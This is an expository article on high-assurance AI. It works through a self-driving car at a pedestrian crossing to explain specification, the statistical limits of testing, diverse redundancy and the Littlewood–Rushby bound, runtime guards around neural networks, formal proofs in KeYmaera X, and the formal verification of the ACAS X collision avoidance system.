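# Combining symbolic, probabilistic and neural methods in high-assurance AI

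## What high assurance demands, and four kinds of method

High-assurance AI deals with systems whose failure can kill people or do other grave harm, such as driverless cars, aircraft collision avoidance and programs that recommend drug doses. High assurance means justified confidence, before and during use, that a system will cause serious harm no more often than a very low stated rate. Engineers have long achieved it for flight software and railway signals, where people wrote down the intended behaviour line by line. A neural network learns its behaviour from training data, which makes this confidence harder to establish, so many researchers combine networks with methods based on logic, probability or causal models. Researchers still disagree about whether such combinations improve safety more than a single method does.

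A car nearing a pedestrian crossing shows what each method contributes. The car is travelling at 50 km/h and is 40 metres from the crossing, just under three seconds away. A neural network uses the camera image to detect whether someone is at the crossing. This is the car's perception system, which turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings. A controller, which may be a second network, then sets the speed and the brakes. A rule in the car's software requires the car to be able to stop before the crossing if someone is there. The first network sometimes makes mistakes, so the engineers also need the probability that someone is there, given the network's output. After the car brakes, an investigator may want to know whether it braked because of the person or because of a shadow beside her.

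### Specification, verification and validation

A specification is a precise statement, usually in logic, of what a system must or must not do. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of several kinds. A safety requirement forbids the system from ever entering an unsafe state, a performance requirement sets a time limit for reaching a desired state, and a reliability requirement fixes the starting conditions from which the system must always reach that state. For the car, a safety requirement might be that it is never on the crossing while a person is on it. Verification means showing that a system or component meets its specification, by proof where possible.

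A car that never leaves the garage meets this specification. So does a car that passes at full speed a few centimetres from a child on the kerb, since the kerb is not part of the crossing. Validation is the separate job of checking whether the specification is the right one, and a proof cannot do this because it starts from the specification. In *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) warn that a model may provably satisfy a formal specification and still fail to behave as its user intended. The specification may not capture the requirement, or the model may not use the symbols in it with the meaning people gave them. For example, if the car's software applies "person" only to upright shapes above a certain height, a correct proof about "person" does not protect people in wheelchairs.

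A guarantee may also hold only under a system's operating conditions, the stated circumstances in which it is meant to work (standards call them the operational design domain). For a self-driving car, these might be daylight, a dry road and a speed below 60 km/h. Marra and colleagues list such guarantees among the fallbacks for cases where full certification is out of reach, along with bounds on probabilities and the certification of single components. Certifying single components leaves a gap, however. Engineers might prove that the controller always stops the car in time once the detector reports a person, but that proof would not cover how often the detector misses one. According to Marra and colleagues, when guarantees on the parts carry over to the whole system is still a research question.

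Engineers collect all this in an assurance case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The argument for the car would have to include the proof about the controller, test results for the detector, the operating conditions, and reasons to believe that these fit together.

### What goes in and what comes out

Logic takes in statements and rules and puts out conclusions that follow from them, each with a proof. Platzer (2024), in *Intersymbolic AI*, uses a wet road as his example:

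(rain → wet) ∧ ¬wet → ¬rain

If rain always makes the road wet, and the road is not wet, then it is not raining. This inference is correct whatever "rain" and "wet" stand for, because logic is neutral about its subject matter. That neutrality is also a weakness, because somebody must write down the relevant facts about roads and weather before any useful conclusion follows. The formula also cannot establish that the road in a given picture is dry, so Platzer uses a neural network for that.

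Bayesian probability updates a prior belief using a piece of evidence, based on how likely that evidence would be if the belief were true and if it were false. At the crossing, the prior might come from counts of how often someone is there at that hour, and the evidence is the detector's report. The detector usually attaches a score to its report, such as 0.7, but that score is not necessarily a probability. Marra and colleagues point out that forcing a network's output to lie between 0 and 1 guarantees only a valid range, because the computation behind it may not follow the rules for combining probabilities.

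A causal model takes a diagram of which variables influence which, usually along with data, and predicts what happens when someone changes one of them from outside. Past records might show that the car brakes whenever a person is present and a shadow lies on the road. If the person and the shadow always appear together, the records alone cannot separate their effects on braking. The investigator wants to know what the car would have done if the person had been absent and everything else had been the same, and to answer that she needs assumptions about how the parts of the car influence one another. Chiatti and colleagues note that causal methods can also show when the available data and assumptions are not enough to settle such a question.

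A neural network takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel, and puts out other numbers, such as a score for "person". In the basic design each layer computes

x′ = f(Ax + b)

where x is the list of numbers from the layer before, A a table of weights, b a list of offsets and f a fixed nonlinear function. Training adjusts A and b until the outputs fit a large set of examples. Nobody has to define a pedestrian, which is why networks took over image recognition, where hand-written programs had made little headway. The price is that what the network has picked up depends on the examples. Platzer imagines a network that sorts pictures into rain and no rain, after training on pictures in which all the rain fell at night. It may get every one of them right and have learned to recognise darkness. Testing it on pictures held back from the same collection will not expose the mistake, since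 those have the same flaw. A difference between the data a model was trained or calibrated on and the data it meets in use goes by the name of distribution shift.

### Separate traditions, and the expert systems

These methods developed separately partly because they start from different material. Logical AI goes back to the 1950s, when Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote programs that proved theorems, and it needs people who can state knowledge explicitly. Neural networks need data and computing power, and flourished once both became plentiful. Platzer traces the divide to the methods' building blocks, because each symbol in a formula has a meaning, but no one can name a meaning for a single weight in the middle of a network. He places probabilistic methods on both sides, counting inference in Bayesian networks, whose variables have names and meanings, as symbolic and numerical sampling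 as subsymbolic. Causal modelling overlaps with both, since it combines a symbolic diagram with statistical estimates.

Researchers also disagreed in principle about whether neural networks need a specific mechanism for manipulating symbols. In *Neurosymbolic AI*, a news feature published in Communications of the ACM around 2022, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said flatly that they do not. He also observed that the usual training algorithm requires every module to be differentiable, which roughly means smooth enough for the error to pass back through it. Marra and colleagues list a version of this second point among the field's misconceptions, because training needs gradients for the network's own weights, and several techniques can obtain them even when the training loop includes a symbolic solver that is not differentiable.

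Symbolic AI had also disappointed by then. Expert systems, its main commercial product in the 1980s, held a specialist's knowledge as hundreds or thousands of if-then rules. Each rule could look sensible on its own while the set as a whole was contradictory or full of gaps. In a small example from Preece's *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems*, one rule makes every teaching assistant a member of staff, another makes every enrolled teaching assistant a student, and the experts have declared that nobody can be both.

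The stakes were higher in ONCOCIN, a system that advised doctors at Stanford's cancer clinic. Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, in *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, describe a program that checked ONCOCIN's rules while the system was being built. For one drug in one course of chemotherapy, the checker tabulated the eight possible combinations of three conditions. In one combination two rules gave different doses, and in two others no rule applied. All three faults were among the four combinations in which the patient's blood counts called for a lower dose. Suwa and colleagues doubted that testing alone could clear such a rule base of errors, even after hundreds of trial runs. The checker needed no patient records because the rules were explicit and a program could compare them pair by pair. Cancer specialists still had to judge whether a dose was medically right and whether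 a gap mattered, since some combinations, such as a pregnant man, never occur.

The other problem was upkeep. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway et al., 1987) reports that XCON, which the Digital Equipment Corporation used to configure its computers, had grown to 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year. The system performed satisfactorily but became harder and harder to change. Wright (1993) named the effort of keeping the rules current, consistent and valid as the system's most serious drawback.

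### Ways of joining them

A neurosymbolic system is one in which a neural network and an explicit symbolic component both take part in producing the result. For the car, engineers could build the join in several ways:

- **A guard around a network.** A small program compares speed and distance many times a second, and brakes if the neural controller is about to leave it too late.
- **Rules inside training.** The training procedure penalises the detector whenever it reports both "person on the crossing" and "crossing clear" for the same image.
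- **A network that proposes and a tool that checks.** A network drafts a braking program along with a proof that it is safe, and a proof checker accepts or rejects the proof.
- **A chain of evidence across components.** Engineers combine the detector's measured error rate, the proof about the controller and a causal analysis of past incidents into one argument about the whole car.

Henry Kautz's scheme, one of many for sorting such designs, has six types in ascending order of integration, which *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) summarises. The lowest type is an ordinary neural network, and the highest is a complete fusion of neural and symbolic reasoning that, by Kautz's account, no existing system had reached. The four between them are a symbolic problem solver that calls on a network for hints (as in AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program), a network and a symbolic program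 working side by side, a network whose training follows symbolic rules, and a network with rules encoded in its weights and training objective. The ranking is a poor guide to safety, though. A guard is about the loosest form of integration possible, since the network inside it need not change at all. Yet a guard can enforce a limit, provided that its model of the surroundings is correct, while a penalty in training only encourages the network to respect that limit.

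Platzer's term "intersymbolic AI" is deliberately wider than "neurosymbolic". It covers any combination of parts that carry meaning with parts that do not, including combinations that use numerical optimisation and no neural network. Van Bekkum and colleagues (2021) instead drew each system as a diagram, in a notation called boxology. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026) uses this notation to describe thirteen ways of coupling a language model with rules. Rectangles stand for data, hexagons for models, ovals for processes and triangles for people, so a reader can see where a model's output becomes a symbol that a rule relies on.

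Much of the catalogue by Handschuh and colleagues concerns which component controls which, and parts of it apply to the car as well as to a language model. In one pattern, several sources each give a verdict, the system follows the strictest, and a missing verdict counts as a reason for caution. One of their general requirements is that failures stay distinct, so that a failed call is never treated as an "unknown". In the car, a camera failure must not be reported to the controller as an empty crossing. They also report cases in which the language model alone did as well as the hybrid or better, so a coupling has to be justified.

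### Differences of degree

The borders between types of system are less sharp than sorting them suggests. Chiatti and colleagues instead describe a system by its position on four scales: reasoning, assurances, interfacing and learning (RAIL). Interfacing means exchanging information with people, who give the system guidance and receive explanations from it. The table places two systems on these scales. One is AlphaProof, from Google DeepMind, which proves mathematical theorems by having a neural network propose steps that the proof-checking language Lean accepts or rejects. The other is a language model that can run programs and query databases.

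| Scale | Range | AlphaProof | Language model with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | From implicit pattern-matching to formal inference | Formal proofs, though the choice of the next step stays implicit | Implicit inference that alternates with explicit tool calls |
| Assurances | From no requirements in training to correctness by design | Lean guarantees each finished proof | Running and testing programs filters out faulty results; some systems add formal verification |
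| Interfacing | From hidden numerical states to symbols with a fixed meaning | Users can supply lemmas (intermediate results); the system cannot explain why it proposes one | People can read the programs and calls, which need exact syntax |
| Learning | From fixed knowledge, through learning from data alone, to learning in which data and knowledge reshape each other | New lemmas change how the system represents a problem, and can serve in other problems | Mostly prior training on data, then prompting or feedback from the results of running programs |

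The placements are judgements. Chiatti and colleagues call their treatment qualitative and leave formal definitions and measurements to later work. The separate scales still show differences that a single label would hide. AlphaProof, for example, is near the top for assurances but low for explaining itself. This combination is possible because a proof checker checks whether each step is valid, regardless of where it came from.

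This arrangement only partly works for the car. Lean can check whether a proof is correct because the theorem, the axioms and the permitted steps are all written as symbols. An engineer can express the car's speed, its braking force and the distance to the crossing as symbols too. But for the claim "a person is there", she has only the detector's report and no rule for checking it against the pixels.

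## The argument for using more than one kind of method

Engineers who have no rule for checking the detector's reports can still count how often the reports are wrong. The argument for using several methods begins with the limits of such counting. The usual target for failures that could destroy an airliner is about one per billion flight hours. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives a similar figure for critical computer systems in general, typically less than one failure in a billion demands. A demand is an occasion on which the system has to act, such as a person stepping onto the crossing.

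### The limits of testing

Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for T hours without failing is

e^(−λT)

With λ = 10⁻⁹ and T = 10⁹ hours, this comes to e⁻¹, so a system that only just misses the target would have a 37% chance of passing a billion-hour test. To bring that chance down to 5%, the test would have to last three billion hours. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need 114 years to complete even one billion hours, and any change to the software in that time would raise the question of whether the earlier hours still counted. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, concluded that statistical methods cannot establish such low failure rates for ordinary software or for software with built-in backups.

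For cars, matching human drivers is a much less demanding standard. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, estimates in its *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) that there were 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2025. At 30 miles an hour, that is roughly 3 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, about three hundred times the airliner figure, so a large fleet can gather useful evidence within years.

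Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, publishes the crash record of its cars when they run without a human driver. They had driven 271.3 million miles this way by the end of June 2026. The table compares their crash record with Waymo's estimates for human drivers in the same areas, and includes crashes regardless of fault.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
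| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Seven of the crashes injured a pedestrian, compared with about 93 expected for human drivers. The human injury rate is adjusted upward because about a third of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would still be nearly four times Waymo's.

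An outside study supports the same conclusion. For *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety examined federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024, keeping only the crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers and 68% fewer crashes overall, though in Austin, where the sample was small, their overall crash rate was 4% higher. Together, the two sets of figures are good evidence that these cars injure fewer people than average human drivers would on the same streets.

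They do not yet support the same claim about deaths. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports a calculation by RAND, an American research institute, that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles. The formula above gives the same result, since e^(−λT) falls to 5% when λT is about 3. Waymo has driven almost that far, but not without a death. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and fell into the road, where an oncoming car hit and killed the rider.

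That article uses only federal reports from June 2025 to May 2026, so the full record may include other deaths. Even if this death were the only one in 271.3 million miles, the upper 95% limit on the death rate would be about 1.75 per 100 million miles, well above the human rate of 1.10. Waymo would then need about another 160 million miles without a death to bring the limit down to the human rate, and more if there were other deaths. The death is counted even though the Waymo did not cause it, because the human figure also includes deaths regardless of fault. The comparison is still rough, because the national figure covers motorways and country roads. Waymo itself says it has too few miles to test deaths separately. A modest improvement would take far longer to demonstrate. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites a RAND estimate of 5 billion miles for a death rate 20% below the human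 one, but criticises the statistical approximation behind it as inaccurate when crashes are few.

Even the claim about injuries holds only for the conditions in which the cars drove. The comparison leaves out freeways, and the cities get no appreciable snow. It also pools many software releases, so no single version drove all 271.3 million miles. Philip Koopman writes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that there is more to safety than a net failure rate, since a good average can hide local concentrations of risk or a transfer of risk from some people to others.

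All this evidence also becomes available only after the cars are on the road. Waymo decides beforehand whether a release is safe enough, using a safety case (its term for an assurance case), and later checks that decision against the crash record. Evidence before deployment has to come from a source other than miles driven, and one old proposal was to build the system several times.

### Failures that coincide

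In N-version programming, which dates from 1978, separate teams write N programs from the same specification, and a vote among the programs' outputs decides each result. If two programs each fail once in a thousand demands, and their failures are independent, they fail together only once in a million. Engineers could then reach very low failure rates with components that are practical to test.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether independently written programs fail independently. Students at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of one program, each of which had to pass 200 acceptance tests. The researchers then ran every version on a million inputs chosen to resemble real use. The programs were individually very reliable, but two or more failed together on 1,255 of the inputs,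 about ten times as many as expected if failures were independent. The experiment used only one problem and student programmers, so the factor of ten may not hold elsewhere.

*Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) describes new experiments with the method, now that language models can write many versions cheaply. Versions from a single model, or from models trained on largely the same code, may well share more mistakes than the students' programs did, but this needs testing.

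Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller offered an explanation for such results, which Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, summarise. Some inputs are hard for everybody. Let θA(x) be the probability that a program developed by method A fails on input x, and θB(x) the same for method B. Their averages over all inputs, fA and fB, are the overall failure probabilities of the two methods. The probability that both programs fail on the same input is then

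P(both fail) = fA × fB + Cov(θA, θB)

The last term, the covariance, is positive when inputs that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B, and negative when B tends to do well where A does badly.

Suppose two camera-based detectors at the crossing each miss a person once in a thousand demands. All the misses occur in the same 1% of demands, when the sun is low behind the person, and there each detector misses one person in ten. If the detectors miss people independently of each other within that 1%, both miss the same person with probability 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁴. This is a hundred times the 10⁻⁶ expected if their misses were independent across all demands. If one camera is replaced with a radar that has the same overall miss rate but misses people only in a different 1% of demands, at least one detector reports the person every time.

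The basic reason to combine different kinds of methods is that they have a better chance of failing on different inputs. Two networks trained on the same pictures will probably have trouble with the same pictures. Experience with aircraft is encouraging. According to Littlewood and Rushby, Airbus flight control systems with diverse software have flown for a very long time, apparently with no critical failure in the diverse parts. But engineers still have to estimate the covariance in the formula for each system, and at very low failure rates that takes about as many trials as measuring joint failures directly.

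### A bound that avoids the covariance

Littlewood and Rushby found a way round this problem for one arrangement. Their work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can each shut down the reactor alone. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of software, too many for anyone to credibly claim that it has no faults, so its target was a failure probability of at most 10⁻³ per demand. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, and engineers might plausibly argue that its design has no faults.

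Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Let pA be the probability that A fails on a randomly chosen demand. Let pB be the probability that B is imperfect, which means that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. The bound follows in four steps:

1. The system fails only when A and B both fail on the same demand.
2. A perfect B never fails, so the system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect.
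3. An imperfect B might still work on most demands, but assume the worst, that it fails whenever A does. Then P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect).
4. B's imperfection is a fixed property of its design and does not vary from one demand to the next. For a given pA, learning that B is imperfect therefore leaves the chance that A fails on this demand unchanged, and the two probabilities multiply:

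P(system fails) ≤ pA × pB

If pA is 10⁻³ and the engineers are 99% sure that B is perfect, so that pB is 10⁻², the system fails at most once in 100,000 demands. Supporting the figure for A with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 randomly chosen demands without a failure, while testing the whole system directly at 10⁻⁵ would take about 300,000. B needs a different kind of evidence, such as a formal specification, a proof that the program meets it, and tests without a single failure, since one failure would refute the claim of perfection.

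The argument does not hold if B is merely reliable. Suppose B is known to fail on one demand in a hundred. Those failures might include every demand on which A fails, and the whole system would then fail once in a thousand demands, as often as A alone. Step 4 no longer applies, because whether B fails now depends on how hard the demand is. A neural pedestrian detector cannot serve as B for the same reason. Nobody expects it to be free of errors, so pB would be practically 1 and the bound would reduce to pA.

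A second difficulty is that nobody knows pA and pB exactly, and an assessor's beliefs about them may be linked. If A fails a test because its developers misread the requirements, she may suspect B's developers of the same misreading. Suppose she thinks there is a 90% chance that the requirements are sound, in which case both probabilities are practically zero, and a 10% chance that they are flawed, in which case pA is 10⁻² and pB is 10⁻¹. Her average estimates are still 10⁻³ and 10⁻², but the average of the product is 0.1 × 10⁻² × 10⁻¹ = 10⁻⁴, ten times the earlier answer.

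Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by setting aside a probability C for faults that affect both channels, and by assuming that such a fault makes the system fail every time. With PA and PB as the assessor's average estimates, the bound becomes

P(system fails) ≤ C + PA × PB

They suggest 10⁻⁵ as a cautious value for C, in line with the limits that British assessors place on such claims. In the example, this doubles the bound to 2 × 10⁻⁵. However good the two channels become, the bound cannot fall below C. (Conservative Bayesian inference, which draws the most cautious conclusion from partly stated beliefs, takes up a similar problem.)

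In the car, the neural controller could be A and a small braking program B. If both rely on the same detector, both fail when it misses a person, and that failure counts towards C. If the detector misses a person in one of every 10,000 demands, C is at least 10⁻⁴, whatever is proved about the braking program. An Airbus A330 accident near Learmonth, Australia, in 2008 showed the danger of a shared sensor path. It happened because of a poor algorithm for filtering spikes out of sensor data, and that software had no diverse backup.

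The braking program can also brake when it should not. Shutting down a reactor unnecessarily mostly means lost output, but a car that brakes hard when nobody is in its way may cause a collision behind it. Littlewood and Rushby analyse such unwanted actions separately because adding a second channel that can trigger the response makes them more likely.

### How much to trust the learned part

Bloomfield and Rushby generalise this kind of architecture into the "dependability perspective". They argue that very low failure rates require a near-complete understanding of how a system works, which is not possible for a trained network because its behaviour comes from training on a limited set of examples. They conclude that the safety argument should depend on the network as little as possible. Simpler components monitor the network and intervene when necessary, and conventional, highly assured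 software monitors those components.

They contrast this with the trustworthiness perspective, which seeks assurance for the learned part itself through careful training, fine-tuning, internal safeguards and automated examination. They say its supporters often fail to assess realistically how much harm a failure could do and how much confidence is needed that it will not happen. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, go further, calling the alignment of opaque models an intractable problem and urging engineers to pursue the safe use of AI instead of safe AI.

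At the crossing, a braking program cannot protect a person whom nothing has detected, and conventional software is poor at finding people in camera images. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that guards for a self-driving car will usually need some learned perception, so they consider both perspectives necessary. To limit how much the learned perception must be trusted, they suggest diverse detectors, several layers of defence, and operating conditions divided into small, closely defined pieces. With diverse detectors, covariance matters again, so somebody still has to show that the detectors rarely miss the same person. The dependability view is most convincing where a conventional program can calculate the limit, as with braking distances. For perception, much of the improvement has to come from the learned part or from better sensors.

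They also remark that combining symbolic AI with learning does not by itself solve the assurance problem of either. The chemotherapy rules in ONCOCIN had contradictions and gaps even though no network was involved, and a network that supplied the blood counts would not have repaired them. A rule that acts on a network's output does not make the network's errors rarer. The bound of pA × pB requires one component to be simple enough that it could be perfect and able to make the system safe on its own.

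### One network from camera to brakes

Some developers of self-driving cars reject the division into components and train a single network to turn camera images directly into steering and braking. They argue that dividing the system loses information. If the detector reports only "person, two metres from the kerb", the controller cannot take into account that the person is chasing a ball. Engineers have to decide in advance what each component will report, and each interface is another place for mistakes.

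In October 2025, Ashok Elluswamy, who led Tesla's AI software, argued that the boundaries between perception, prediction and planning are ill-defined, and that human values are easier to learn from data than to write as code. Wayve, a British company, argues that a learned driving system can adapt to new cities and vehicles more easily than one that depends on detailed maps and hand-written rules.

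Elluswamy also appealed to "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods which exploit growing computing power had repeatedly beaten methods with built-in human knowledge. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He argued that the built-in knowledge helped at first but later held progress back.

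The history is good evidence about performance but much weaker evidence about assurance, because a Go program that blunders once in ten thousand games can still be the best player in the world, while a car that runs into one pedestrian in ten thousand is unacceptable. A single network may well drive better than a system of separate parts, but engineers may still be unable to show before deployment how rarely it fails. It also may not produce intermediate reports, such as "a person is there", that a guard or an accident investigator could examine, although developers can train it to produce them as an extra output.

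The two camps disagree less than they seem to. A single network could serve as channel A in Littlewood and Rushby's arrangement, since the bound requires only a measured failure rate for A. The camps still disagree about whether a separate guard does more good than harm. A guard that brakes whenever someone stands within two metres of the kerb would make a busy street impassable, while one with a margin of 20 centimetres would react too late to a child who runs out. Waymo's record does not resolve this disagreement, because it measures a whole service, including staff who can assist the car on request, and does not isolate the effect of the software's architecture.

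### DARPA's test of the hybrid approach

DARPA, the US military's research agency, set up a programme to find out whether hybrid systems are better. The programme, *ANSR* (Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning), aims to develop algorithms that combine symbolic reasoning with learning from data for use in autonomous military systems. It defines a trustworthy system as one that withstands both natural disturbances and deliberate attacks, behaves predictably with respect to a specification, and comes with an assurance framework that combines different kinds of evidence about safety and risk.

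The programme starts from the complaint that when engineers find a defect in a trained network, their main remedy is to retrain it, with no guarantee that the defect will disappear. A guard can keep the vehicle safe in the meantime, but it will intervene often if the network is brittle, and a vehicle that keeps falling back on its emergency behaviour does not complete its mission. This is a reason to improve the learned part even where the guard works perfectly.

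DARPA hypothesises that many of the weaknesses of machine learning come from its inability to use background knowledge, including knowledge of how observations are causally linked. It also hypothesises that algorithms which acquire symbolic knowledge and reason with it at scale will cope better with new situations and provide evidence for assurance. Its description of the programme gives no measured comparison between hybrid and purely learned systems. A fair comparison would run both on the same missions, with the same sensors and comparable training data, and count how often each caused harm, needed its guard to intervene and completed its mission.

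The programme also supported Bloomfield and Rushby's 2024 report, whose research agenda includes new methods of hazard analysis, layered architectures that check a system while it runs, assurance for learned perception, and a better understanding of human and machine cognition.

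## What logic can specify and prove

Engineers can specify what the car must do once it receives a report from the detector, and prove that a braking program does it, even if they have no way to check the report. Littlewood and Rushby's bound requires this kind of evidence for its simple channel.

### From a requirement to a formula

Ordinary logic describes a single moment. Temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli brought into computer science in 1977, adds operators for time, chiefly □ ("always") and ◇ ("eventually"). The requirement that the car is never on the crossing while a person is on it becomes

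□ ¬(person on crossing ∧ car on crossing)

A car that stays in the garage satisfies this, so the engineers add a requirement that it cannot satisfy:

□ (trip requested → ◇ car at destination)

A single recorded violation refutes the first formula, but no finite recording can refute the second, because the car might still arrive later. Engineers therefore often replace "eventually" with a deadline.

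Neither formula tells the braking program when to act. For that the engineers need the stopping distance at speed v, with reaction time t and braking b:

v·t + v²/(2b)

The first term is the distance the car covers before the brakes take effect, and the second is the distance it covers while braking. At 10 m/s (36 km/h), with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking of 5 m/s², the total is 5 + 10 = 15 metres. At 50 km/h it is about 26 metres, so a car 40 metres away has roughly one second left before it must brake. The rule is never to be closer than this to an occupied crossing without braking. If d is the distance to the crossing, the rule reads

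□ (occupied ∧ d < v·t + v²/(2b) → brakes commanded)

### Solvers

A satisfiability (SAT) solver takes a formula whose variables are true or false and searches for values that make the formula true. To prove a claim, engineers give the solver the claim's negation. Any values it finds are a counterexample, and if it proves that none exist, the claim holds in every case.

The program that checked ONCOCIN's chemotherapy rules could list all eight combinations of three conditions, but thirty conditions would have more than a billion. A SAT solver avoids trying most of them by setting one variable to true or false, working out what follows, and backing up when it reaches a contradiction. It also records the choices that caused the contradiction so it never tries them together again.

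Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers do the same for formulas that also contain arithmetic. Suppose an engineer wants to confirm that 15 metres is enough for a car to stop at any speed up to 10 m/s. She runs the solver to search for a v between 0 and 10 with 0.5v + v²/10 > 15, and it reports that none exists. If she raises the limit to 14 m/s, the solver may return v = 14, at which the car needs 26.6 metres.

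Every known method takes exponentially long on some formulas, since each extra variable can double the work. Formulas from real engineering usually have enough structure that solvers can handle very large ones, but it is hard to predict which will be slow.

### A proof about a moving car

The solver's answer concerns one calculation. A real car moves continuously while its program makes decisions at separate moments, a combination known as a hybrid system. Differential dynamic logic can describe both parts in one formula, and a theorem prover called KeYmaera X checks proofs in it. In this logic, [α]P means that P is true after every possible run of the program α. For the car, with a person standing on the crossing, the claim is

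d ≥ v²/(2b) → [(decide; drive)∗] d ≥ 0

In "decide", the car may hold its speed if d ≥ v·t + v²/(2b), and otherwise it brakes at rate b. In "drive", it moves for at most t seconds under the equations of motion. The star means any number of repetitions. The claim is therefore that a car starting with enough room to brake never passes the edge of the crossing.

There are infinitely many runs, so the proof uses a loop invariant, a statement that is true at the start and stays true through every round. Here the invariant is d ≥ v²/(2b), which means the car still has room to brake to a stop.

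1. The invariant is true at the start, because it is the starting condition.
2. If the program holds its speed, d was at least v·t + v²/(2b). The car covers at most v·t before the next decision, which leaves at least v²/(2b).
3. If the program brakes for s seconds, the car covers vs − bs²/2. Its speed falls to v − bs, and the braking distance from that speed is (v − bs)²/(2b), which equals v²/(2b) − (vs − bs²/2). The room available and the room needed have shrunk by the same amount, so the invariant is still true.
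4. Since v²/(2b) is never negative, d is never negative either.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (Strauss and Mitsch, 2023) uses an invariant of the same kind to prove in KeYmaera X that a car does not hit the one it is following.

The proof covers every combination of speed and starting distance that meets the condition, which no amount of testing could do, but it depends on all its assumptions. The table shows how fast a car travelling at 10 m/s, which should be able to stop in exactly 15 metres, would be moving when it reached the crossing if one assumption failed.

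| Assumption | Failure | Speed at the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Grip: the car can always brake at 5 m/s² | A slippery surface allows only 2 m/s² | 28 km/h |
| Delay: the brakes take effect within 0.5 seconds | They take 1 second | 25 km/h |
| Correct distance | The sensor reads 15 metres when the true distance is 12 | 20 km/h |
| No acceleration during the delay | The car accelerates at 2 m/s² | 17 km/h |
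| The person is already there and stands still | Someone steps out when the car is 10 metres away | 25 km/h |

The proof also assumes that the detector reports the person, that the speed reading is correct, that nothing pushes the car from behind, and that the car's software matches the model, including how it rounds numbers.

Engineers can weaken some of these assumptions, but the proof becomes harder. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) contains proofs that allow for moving obstacles, uncertain sensor readings and imprecise actuators. It also proves that the robots can reach a goal, which rules out a robot that is safe only because it never moves.

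### The verification of ACAS X

Researchers have tried these methods on an industrial design, ACAS X, a collision avoidance system from the US Federal Aviation Administration. When another aircraft comes too close, ACAS X advises the pilot to climb, descend, or limit or maintain vertical speed. The advice comes mainly from a large table of scores, which the designers computed by penalising near collisions heavily and alerts lightly. A near collision means two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

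The table was too large to verify directly. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) instead worked out a safe region for each piece of advice, the positions and speeds from which following the advice cannot lead to a near collision. For "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more", the lowest path the pilot could take is a curve while the aircraft gains vertical speed and then a straight line. The advice is safe if the other aircraft always stays beside or below the protected zone around that path. They proved the regions correct in KeYmaera, the predecessor of KeYmaera X, and then compared them with the table at all 648,591,384,375 of its grid points.

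Assuming that pilots take three seconds to react, they found counterexamples at 2.3% of the points, or about 15 billion. At each of these, the table's advice fell outside its safe region even though other advice would have been provably safe. The remaining 97.7% includes points where no advice was provably safe, so it is not a safety score.

In one counterexample, which assumes the pilot reacts immediately, the pilot is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute. The other aircraft is 1,200 feet higher and 4,000 feet ahead, and is descending at the same rate. If both had carried on, they would have passed about 1,000 feet apart vertically. The table's advice was "do not climb". If the pilot had levelled off, the aircraft would have met about 20 seconds later, within 67 feet of each other's altitude. The researchers traced the fault largely to poor estimates of horizontal timing in the table, and the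 developers began improving those estimates.

Many counterexamples were less alarming because ACAS X deliberately delays disruptive advice and can correct itself later. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) therefore verified larger regions that allow for one later correction. This reduced the number of counterexamples to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on how quickly and sharply the pilot reacts. The remaining cases deserve more attention because a later correction might come too late.

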